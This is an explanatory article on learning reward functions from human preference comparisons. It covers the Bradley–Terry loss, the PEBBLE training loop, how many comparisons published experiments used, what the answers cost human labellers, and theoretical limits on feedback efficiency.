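# Learning reward functions from human preference comparisons: how much feedback it takes and why it gets stuck

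## How does a machine learn a reward from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act well when nobody can write a formula for what acting well means. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a function that scores behaviour roughly as that person would, and the machine then practises by trial and error until it earns high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and the two labels overlap in the literature. The simplest convention is to use the older label for simulated control and robotics, and RLHF for the same approach applied to language models.

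### A walker and its reward

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) released a set of physics simulations in *DeepMind Control Suite*. One of them is a walker, a jointed two-legged figure that moves only within a vertical plane. Its *state* at any moment is a list of 18 numbers giving the positions and velocities of its parts. The learner receives this state as 24 observations. An *action* is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that the learner uses to choose an action in each state.

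The *reward* is a number that the simulation returns after every step. In the walking task it lies between 0 and 1, and it rises when the torso is upright, high enough off the ground and moving forwards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, can reach 1,000 at most. (Training algorithms usually count later rewards for slightly less, which makes no difference to what follows.)

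Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. The result depends on the reward formula, which can reward behavior its designers didn't want. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the walker on the suite's own formula, and it learned to get the maximum score while walking on one leg. Using 200 comparisons that they answered themselves, they trained a walker that used both legs.

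### Why people compare instead of scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to deep neural networks, reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, such as marks out of 100, especially on control tasks like the walker. To score consistently, a judge has to apply the same scale across hundreds of clips, while a comparison involves only the two clips on the screen.

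A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. But in the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), numeric scores were often significantly noisier per answer than comparisons. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that the error in estimating the quality of a list of items shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer, apart from constant factors, so which kind is better depends on the noise in each answer. Their theorem covers a fixed list of items, each with its own score, which is much simpler than a neural network that must score every posture of a walker.

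Christiano and colleagues also ran a test without the noise in human judgments. A program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and they fitted the reward function to those totals by regression. On the simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better than totals, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that regression on them is hard. On Atari games, neither worked consistently better.

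### From answers to a reward model

Reinforcement learning may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no person can judge all of it. So we use human comparisons of some of it to train a *reward model*, a network $\hat r$ that assigns a number to each state and action, and use the model to judge the rest. Christiano and colleagues needed human comparisons for less than 1% of their learners' behavior.

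A *segment* $\sigma$ is a short clip of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. One *comparison*, or query, asks which of two segments is preferred. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests, turns two such sums into a probability:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

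Only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a return of 2 and the second a return of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ that the judge prefers the first. Training compares this prediction with the actual answer through the *cross-entropy loss*, where $y$ is 1 if the judge chose the first clip and 0 if the second:

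$$\text{loss} = -\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - (1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

If the judge agrees with the model's prediction, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the judge picks the other clip, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. A tie counts as $y = 0.5$ and moves the two predicted returns closer together. Fitting changes the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all the answers. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the returns is $P - y$, which is $-0.27$ if the judge agrees and $0.73$ if the judge disagrees. Agreement therefore widens the gap, and disagreement narrows it more strongly. Answers that the model already predicts with confidence barely change the gap.

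Training on a comparison adjusts the sum of the rewards the network predicts for each step in a clip. If a clip has 50 steps, the judge's choice doesn't show which of them the judge liked, and the network can learn this only from many other clips that share some of the same postures.

The formula rests on two assumptions about the judge. One is that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap grows. But people can press the wrong key however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This matters most for confident predictions. With a gap of 10, one contrary answer adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula and about 3 with the adjustment, so an accidental answer distorts the fit much less.

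The other assumption is that people judge a clip by the reward summed within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one the car is about to crash, and in the other it escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clip, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to *regret*, how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. In the grid world where they tested this, regret predicted real people's answers better than summed reward did, but summed reward remains the usual choice.

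The loss depends only on the difference between two segments' total rewards, so the zero point of the reward model is arbitrary. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total for each segment of $k$ steps by $kc$, which leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. This is harmless for the walker, since every episode lasts 1,000 steps and every policy gains the same $1{,}000c$. If a fall ended the episode, a large positive constant would favour staying up above all else, and a large negative one would favour falling over at once, though both would fit the judge's answers equally well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that this is partly why researchers so often force their tasks to a fixed length.

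### The training loop

Fitting the reward model once, at the start, does not work well. The early clips show only clumsy behaviour, and as the policy improves it reaches states on which the judge has never given an opinion. Christiano and colleagues got poor results, with a simulated judge, when they gathered all the answers at the beginning. The standard procedure therefore alternates between asking and practising. PEBBLE is a good model of it, with the settings that Lee and colleagues used for the walker:

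1. Explore with no goal. For 10,000 steps the policy earns an artificial reward for variety, the logarithm of the distance between its present state and one of the nearest states already in memory. An untrained policy acts at random, and a judge who must choose between two bouts of twitching can convey very little.
2. Choose pairs. The program draws a large batch of candidate pairs, each segment 50 steps long, and a *query-selection rule* decides which of them the judge will see. PEBBLE's usual rule takes the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Another takes the pairs on which an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same answers, disagrees most.
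3. Ask the judge, and store each pair with its answer.
4. Refit the reward model to all the answers so far, old and new. PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three networks.
5. Relabel the stored experience: run every remembered step through the new reward model and overwrite its old reward.
6. Improve the policy on the relabelled experience. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains another network to estimate the return that follows each action and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The walker keeps acting in the meantime, and its new steps join the memory.
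7. After 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, go back to step 2.

A method's *feedback budget* is the maximum number of comparisons it may request. With a budget of 1,400, PEBBLE requests 140 comparisons in each session and reaches the limit after ten sessions.

The memory in steps 5 and 6 is the *replay buffer*, a store of past states, actions and rewards. Algorithms that learn from such a store are *off-policy*, meaning they can use experience that an earlier version of the policy produced. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, then discard it. This wastes data but suits a changing reward, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods. With an off-policy algorithm, the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model is refitted. Suppose the first reward model gave a crawling walker 0.6 a step, and the refitted model gives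 the same crawl 0.1 after the next session. The buffer would then hold both figures for the same behaviour, and the learner would still be training on the old 0.6.

Relabelling removes the conflict, and it takes some computation but no further questions. Lee and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot with 1,400 answers from a simulated judge. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

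### Simulated judges and two kinds of efficiency

The judge in that test was a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the one with the larger total. Most of the numbers in this field come from experiments with such programs, which answer instantly. Because the true reward is known, researchers can also measure exactly how well the trained policy does, which they can't do with a person's unwritten wishes.

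Simulated teachers are also unrealistically accurate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, therefore includes teachers with faults: one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one puts more weight on the end of the clip. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both did fairly well when the teacher always answered correctly, but often did poorly when it could make mistakes.

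Scripted teachers also differ from people in ways that these faults don't capture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows an example from a maze task in which the human judge saw that the simulated robot was heading the right way, but the scripted teacher, which only compared summed rewards, gave the wrong label. Some methods also scored better with scripted teachers than with people on easy tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found the reverse for one method, whose performance dropped significantly when scripted answers replaced human ones. Scores obtained with scripted teachers therefore can't simply be lowered by a fixed amount to estimate how a method would do with people.

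A judge who sometimes errs can reveal that two clips have similar summed rewards by wavering between them, whereas a faultless judge reveals only which sum is larger. Knox and colleagues proved that, if judges do go by summed reward, even unlimited noise-free answers may fail to identify a reward function with the right best policies.

*Feedback efficiency* is the performance a method reaches with a given number of comparisons, and *environment-sample efficiency* is the performance it reaches with a given number of simulator steps. Simulator steps are easier to obtain than human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' human judges took 3 to 5 seconds over an average question, so 1,400 answers would take one to two hours of steady attention for one task. Lee and colleagues argue in the PEBBLE paper that the two kinds of efficiency are connected, because a learner that needs more steps to improve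 also needs supervision for longer. B-Pref measures feedback efficiency by fixing the number of comparisons and dividing the trained policy's return by the return that ordinary reinforcement learning gets from the true reward. A walker with a return of 760 would score 0.8 if ordinary training reached 950.

More feedback does not always raise a low score, because the policy may be stuck in a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. For example, a walker that shuffles on its knees may slow down with every slight change of gait and still be far from walking upright. In preference learning, the policy also produces the clips that the judge compares, so getting stuck can limit what the judge sees. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports that, in experiments with simulated judges, existing methods can become trapped and then need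 excessive feedback.

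## How many comparisons does training take?

Researchers have used between 50 and 10,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot one behaviour. At the low end, they taught short tricks and judged the results by eye. A humanoid figure trained with 10,000 comparisons learned to stand, and scored about three quarters as high as one trained on the true reward. Most published counts come from scripted teachers rather than people, so they are hard to convert into a person's time.

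### Published budgets

The oldest counts in the table below come from Christiano and colleagues, who asked people for 700 comparisons on each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried four different numbers of comparisons on nine Atari games, with a learner that could also start from recordings of an expert's play. PEBBLE followed in 2021, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reran it with as few as 60 comparisons.

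| Study | Task | Comparisons | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight robot tasks | 700 | People, one run per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| | The same tasks | 1,400 | Scripted, five runs | Slightly better than the true reward |
| | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | People, one run per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| | Backflips by a one-legged hopper | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, judged by eye |
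| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Nine Atari games | 1,133 to 6,800 | Mostly scripted, three runs | With about 1,000 comparisons and an expert's recordings, better than imitation alone in seven games |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE), 2021 | Walker, cheetah and quadruped | 1,400 | Scripted, ten runs | Equal to training on the true reward |
| | A quadruped waving a front leg | 200 | The researchers | Learned, judged by eye |
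| | Backflip by a one-legged hopper | 50 | The researchers | Learned, judged by eye |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | PEBBLE on six locomotion tasks | 60 to 10,000 | Scripted, five runs | 6% to 77% of the true-reward score |

PEBBLE gets more from each answer than the 2017 learner did, because it explores before requesting comparisons and reuses old experience. But the drop from 900 comparisons to 50 in four years doesn't measure how much more, because a number of comparisons that worked is only an upper bound on what the task required. Nobody reported whether the 2017 learner would have succeeded with 300, and neither backflip has a score that would show which one is better.

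Other rows suggest the opposite. In 2017, a learner trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks. In 2021, Lee and colleagues rebuilt that method with a newer on-policy algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons answered by a script, but it still did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The same general method therefore seemed to need at least three times as many comparisons as it had four years earlier, although the robots came from a different suite of simulations and the baseline algorithm had also changed.

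Work from 2026 still treats comparisons as scarce. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot arms on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, with a scripted teacher that can give only a fixed number of answers. The learner models how the world responds to its actions and plans with that model until the answers run out. In most tasks it succeeded earlier than learners that did not plan this way. This improves environment-sample efficiency, which can matter a great deal on a real robot, but it doesn't show how far the number of comparisons could fall.

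### One method at several budgets

Testing one method on one task and changing only the number of comparisons gives a better guide than the table above. Hu and colleagues did this with PEBBLE, using a scripted teacher that never makes a mistake. The scores below are average returns over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The last column gives the ratio that B-Pref also uses.

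| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE's score | True-reward score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 949 | 0.22 |
| | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 949 | 0.41 |
| | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 949 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 812 | 0.37 |
| | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 812 | 0.64 |
| | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 812 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 660 | 0.25 |
| | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 660 | 0.62 |
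| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 503 | 0.06 |
| | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 503 | 0.77 |

On Walker-walk, each extra comparison adds about 4.6 points to the score between 60 and 100 comparisons, and about 3.6 points between 100 and 150. If the second rate held, PEBBLE would match the true reward at roughly 250 comparisons. But gains often shrink near the top of a curve, and the experiment that matched the true reward on this task used 1,400 comparisons.

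The number of comparisons the walker needs therefore depends on the score that counts as success. Reaching half the true-reward score takes somewhere between 100 and 150 comparisons. For 90% of that score, 150 is too few, and this experiment doesn't show how many would be enough. Any claim about how many comparisons a task needs should state the target score, and it usually helps to report how many of the runs reached it.

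On Humanoid-stand, PEBBLE had learned almost nothing at 5,000 comparisons but reached 77% of the true-reward score at 10,000. A researcher who tested only the smaller budget might reasonably have concluded that the method can't do the task. We can't tell from two results whether there is a sharp threshold between these budgets or the score rises gradually from 5,000 onwards, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for another 500 answers.

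Performance on Cheetah-run, in which a two-legged figure earns reward for speed, seems to drop by 22 points between 100 and 140 comparisons. With five runs per budget and standard deviations this large, the standard error of the difference is about 117 points, so chance could easily produce that drop. The data are also compatible with a real improvement of 100 points or more. By the same calculation, the rise on Walker-walk from 60 to 150 is about four standard errors and the rise on Humanoid-stand is about six, so those gains are very unlikely to be noise.

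A dip could also mean that the reward model has actually become worse. Average scores don't show whether it has, because the final score also depends on the policy, which can get stuck by chance in one run and not in the next.

An average success rate can hide large differences between runs. In Meta-World, PEBBLE's success rate at opening a door after 3,000 comparisons averaged 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 39.8 points. Four runs with a success rate of 99.5% and one with a rate of zero would give exactly these figures. Any other set of five rates would have to be nearly as lopsided, because success rates can't go above 100%. Most of the robots seem to have learned to open the door almost every time, while one hardly learned at all. If so, none of the runs had a success rate close to the average. More comparisons might make failed runs rarer, or they might do nothing for a run that has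 already gone wrong.

The size of the robot's body doesn't fully explain the budgets. The humanoid has 67 observations and 21 action numbers against the walker's 24 and 6, which fits the jump from a hundred comparisons for the walker to ten thousand for the humanoid. But the arm that opens the door has only 4 action numbers, and it got 3,000 comparisons. The order of events within a task probably matters too, because the arm has to reach the handle before anything it does to the door can look better or worse. The researchers also chose these budgets before training, so they partly reflect what earlier papers had used.

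### What the answers cost a person

Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that rate, the walker's 100 comparisons would take 5 to 8 minutes, and the 700 for each robot task would take 35 to 58 minutes. The humanoid's 10,000 would take between 8 and 14 hours, but a program gave those answers instead of a person. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, so their full budget of 6,800 labels per game would take about nine hours.

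Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Their estimate assumes that any contractor can do the judging. Labels would cost more if they had to come from a surgeon, or from a factory worker in the middle of a shift.

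Labelling time also leaves out the waiting, since the learner has to practise between batches of questions. In the human experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, which comes to some 40 visits in ten days for the 500 rounds of training. One contractor in the 2017 study strayed from the usual schedule, and the researchers blamed this for irregular progress on the hopper. They also suspected that labelling in bursts concentrates the answers in a narrow range of behaviour, since many of the clips in a burst come from nearly the same policy.

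None of these figures measures fatigue. A tired judge may slow down, press the wrong key more often or stop looking closely at the clips, and an average over the whole job would hide this. The closest evidence is the mistake rate of 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues found in their human labels, but they don't report whether it rose as the work went on. Their range suggests that the scripted teacher in B-Pref that errs 10% of the time has an error rate at the high end for careful contractors, at least for Atari.

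Researchers who study people working alongside robots have more developed ways of measuring effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies published between 2020 and 2025, all with real participants. Researchers most often measured what people contributed by counting the pieces of feedback. Fewer measured *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that people fill in afterwards. Many of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

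Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment in virtual reality. Each participant stood at a workstation and sorted crates by colour while a humanoid robot brought new ones and took the sorted ones away. As a second task, they gave a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group of 23 people could open the feedback panel whenever they liked. The other 21 saw the panel after every third crate the robot carried to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes. The researchers measured effort by the seconds spent on each prompt and the score on the load questionnaire.

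The prompted group gave more feedback, 9.2 answers per person against 5.2, with no credible difference between the groups in cognitive load or time per prompt. Coroiu and colleagues go too far in concluding that prompting yields more data without extra effort. If each prompt takes equally long, answering 1.8 times as many takes 1.8 times as long in total. The estimate for cognitive load is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so a fair-sized difference in either direction is possible.

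The extra answers were also less informative. Ratings given at moments people chose themselves were a much better guide than prompted ratings to how safe those people later said they had felt. Prompted ratings were positive 93% of the time, compared with 78% for unprompted ones. The study's design may partly explain this, because the prompt arrived just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve.

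The participants rated one robot at a time instead of comparing clips, and they gave only nine answers in a quarter of an hour, when a contractor working at 750 an hour would give almost 190. So we can't use the result to predict how someone would feel after 700 comparisons. But it shows that two people can give the same number of answers and convey very different amounts of information, and a feedback budget doesn't measure that difference.

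### Why counts from different papers don't match

Clip length varies between studies. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 robot experiments, people compared two clips, each lasting 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. PEBBLE's standard clip is 50 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues used 25. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people took to judge them grew in proportion to their length. Using longer clips can therefore reduce the number of comparisons without saving people any time. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies in which people compared whole episodes of behaviour, but less than ten times as much human time.

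Papers also differ in which answers they count. Hu and colleagues trained a cheetah to run using 100 preferences from two people, who could skip any pair they found hard to judge. Skipped pairs did not count towards the 100, so the judges may have watched many more. Skipping can also help the learner. In B-Pref's quadruped task, Lee and colleagues got better results from a scripted teacher that skipped pairs in which both clips were poor than from one that judged every pair correctly.

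The timing of the questions also matters. In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons showed behaviour from an untrained policy, and questions then became less frequent as training went on. PEBBLE first explores without using any answers, then asks questions in equal batches. With a budget of 100, Hu and colleagues asked ten questions about the walker every 20,000 steps, so the last batch came at around step 200,000. After that, the policy kept training on a fixed reward model. Spreading the same 100 questions over a longer period would have covered later behaviour but made the reward model worse early on.

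The algorithm that learns from the reward model can also change how much feedback training appears to need. Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores from training without demonstrations with scores from 2017. On the driving game Enduro, their algorithm scored 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons answered by a script, while the 2017 algorithm scored zero with 5,500, although the reward models had the same basic design. The older algorithm rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little success to learn from, and more comparisons alone would probably not have fixed that.

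Most counts would be higher if people answered the comparisons instead of scripted teachers. On the robot tasks in 2017, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better because the instructions told people to prefer an upright posture. On Atari, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Each human result came from a single run, though, and the door-opening figures show how far one run can be from the average.

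Comparison budgets also leave out the feedback needed to tune an algorithm's settings. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task, which took no human effort because a program answered the questions. Someone with a new task and a human judge would have to collect new comparisons for every trial run or accept settings tuned for a different robot. Five trial runs at 700 comparisons each would add 3,500 answers, or three to five hours of judging, before the reported run.

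## How few comparisons could suffice in principle?

Ten correct answers can be enough to find the right reward function among 1,024 candidates if each question halves the number remaining. Experiments use from dozens to thousands of comparisons. Some of the difference comes from limits on what a comparison can convey, and some from what the learner has to find out besides the reward.

### Counting bits

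The one-bit limit on each answer, which *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses, sets a minimum number of comparisons. Suppose a designer writes down 1,024 candidate reward functions, one of which matches the judge's preferences. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, 512 are left after one comparison, 256 after two and one after ten. No method can guarantee success with fewer than ten, because nine answers have only 512 possible combinations.

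If the judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

Learning ten bits then takes at least 19 answers, and being nearly certain of the result takes more. At a mistake rate of 5%, the low end of what Ibarz and colleagues found in their human labels, each answer can provide at most 0.71 bits.

Random questions do worse than this, because earlier answers often make the next one predictable. Ten clips can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a perfect judge must give at least 22 answers to identify the right ranking. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* calculates how many random comparisons it takes to cover every pair, which for ten clips is 198 on average. That is more than necessary, because a ranking requires direct comparisons only for the nine pairs of clips next to each other in it,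 and random questions cover those after about 127 comparisons on average. Sorting gets close to 22, but each question depends on the answers before it, and one wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong place.

### Order without size

A reward function also has to specify how much better one clip is than another, and comparisons convey this poorly when the difference is large. Write $d$ for the true gap between the total rewards of two clips and $s(d)$ for the logistic function, the Bradley–Terry probability that the judge picks the better one. *Fisher information* measures how much one answer reveals about $d$. When the judge picks the better clip, the slope of the log-probability with respect to $d$ is $1-s$, and otherwise it is $-s$. The average of the squared slope is the Fisher information:

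$$I(d) = s(1-s)^2 + (1-s)s^2 = s(d)\,(1-s(d))$$

With $n$ independent answers about the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(d)}$. The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed, by this formula, to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

| Gap $d$ | Judge picks the better clip | Fisher information | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
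| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

At a gap of 10, the judge picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 answers, and at a gap of 12, about once in 163,000. A hundred answers would almost certainly be unanimous in either case, so they couldn't show which gap was the true one.

When a judge compares a walker lying on the floor with one striding along, the first answer gives close to one bit of information if the reward model initially gives each an equal chance of being better. Further comparisons of the same kind add almost nothing, and they can't rank two gaits. A limp and a smooth stride both beat lying down practically every time, so only a direct comparison can reveal the difference between them. Reward gaps large enough to make the answer this predictable arise easily. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model on the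 walker's own reward scale, a difference of 0.2 per step adds up to 10 over a 50-step segment.

Careless mistakes make large gaps even harder to measure. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a mistake is hardly any evidence that the gap is small. At $d = 10$, this reduces the Fisher information by a further factor of about 1,300.

The size of the gap in reward between outcomes can decide which policy is best. Suppose one action always leads to a middling outcome, while another leads to a good outcome half the time and a bad one otherwise. A judge who makes no mistakes ranks the outcomes good, middling, bad, whether or not the middling one is worth more than the average of the other two. Even unlimited answers from this judge therefore can't settle which action is better. Knox and colleagues proved this limit for noise-free answers. Ten such answers can identify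 one of 1,024 candidate reward functions only if the candidates rank some clips differently. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that noisy answers can fail too, if it is unknown how the gap affects the probability of each answer.

### What the theorems guarantee

A *sample-complexity theorem* states how much data an algorithm needs to come within a chosen distance of the best policy with high probability. The results for preference learning are hard to compare because some count comparisons and others count episodes or *regret*. Regret here means the total shortfall from the best policy during training, which differs from the regret that Knox and colleagues use to model a judge.

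Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, count the comparisons in a fixed dataset. They assume that the judge obeys the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with limits on the size of both. In their main case each decision stands alone, as when a program picks one reply to a prompt. They estimate the weights $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If the compared pairs vary in every relevant direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate from $n$ comparisons satisfies

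$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles them. The factor $\gamma$ is $s(1-s)$ evaluated at the largest reward the assumptions allow, so it is the Fisher information of the most lopsided case.

The left-hand side scales each error by how much the compared pairs differed in that direction. Suppose one feature is the height of the walker's torso, and the two clips in every comparison had the same torso height. The answers then contain no information about the weight on height, and an error in that weight adds nothing to the left-hand side.

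So a good fit doesn't guarantee a good policy. A greedy policy takes the option with the highest predicted reward, which may be one that hardly appeared in the data and looked good by luck. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. Their remedy is *pessimism*, which scores each policy by the lowest value still consistent with the answers. In a simulation of this problem, with computer-generated answers and 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights converged but the greedy policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy kept improving.

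The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ is larger when the compared pairs cover the best policy's features less well. If $\Lambda$ doubles, the number of comparisons has to quadruple to keep the loss the same. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems of this kind.

The fitting step is ordinary logistic regression, which any laptop can run. The pessimistic step works for small linear problems, but Zhu and colleagues say it may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. They point to approximations such as keeping the policy close to the one that produced the data. For comparisons of whole trajectories, their guarantee assumes the learner already knows how its actions change the state. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline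 Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also handles whole trajectories in a fixed dataset. It adapts a pessimistic algorithm designed for numerical scores by changing only the reward fit, from least-squares to logistic regression.

Wang and colleagues let the learner request comparisons while it acts, and they count comparisons separately from episodes. They place a program between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that takes numerical rewards. The program stores one reference trajectory from a random policy and the set of all reward functions that still fit the judge's answers. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on the reward gap between that trajectory and the reference. If they do, the program returns that gap without consulting the judge. Otherwise it puts the same comparison to the judge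 many times, converts the share of wins into a reward gap, and discards the functions that don't fit.

The learner then needs no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards, and the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is rather than how long training lasts. But the theorem assumes that the designer knows exactly how the judge's error rate depends on the gap, and that the slope of this relation never falls below some $\alpha > 0$.

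For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best return takes on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, a tenth of the highest possible return, the formulas give 40,000 episodes and at least 2.56 million comparisons, since $\alpha$, the logistic slope, is never more than 0.25. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. They also describe what this algorithm needs at worst, so an easy ten-state problem might need a tiny fraction of that.

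The algorithm is computationally efficient when the states and actions are few enough to list. Wang and colleagues also cover much larger problems but don't claim efficiency there. No program can keep track of every neural network that fits a set of answers, but an ensemble of three, like PEBBLE's, is a rough substitute.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study the setting closest to the walker in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. The learner doesn't know how its actions change the state. They assume that rewards and state changes are smooth, as defined by a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two situations are, but the reward need not be a weighted sum of a few known features. In each round the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer about which whole episode was better.

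The algorithm fits the reward by logistic regression on the differences between episodes. To encourage exploration, it then adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise in directions that past comparisons covered poorly. Each of the two policies maximizes its own noisy version of the estimate. A fixed bonus for unfamiliar episodes wouldn't work, because nobody can compute it before the episode has happened.

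Pavlovic and colleagues count regret over $K$ rounds. They prove that it grows more slowly than $K$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the dominant term grows as

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\nu}{m}+1$$

where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $m$ is the number of inputs. With one input and $\nu = 2.5$, a common choice, regret grows as $K^{0.70}$, and halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about ten times as many rounds. The walker's observations and actions make 30 inputs. The exponent is then 0.995, and halving the shortfall takes more rounds by a factor with 55 digits. The bound also contains the inverse of the smallest logistic slope, which for ten-step episodes with rewards up to 1 is about 22,000.

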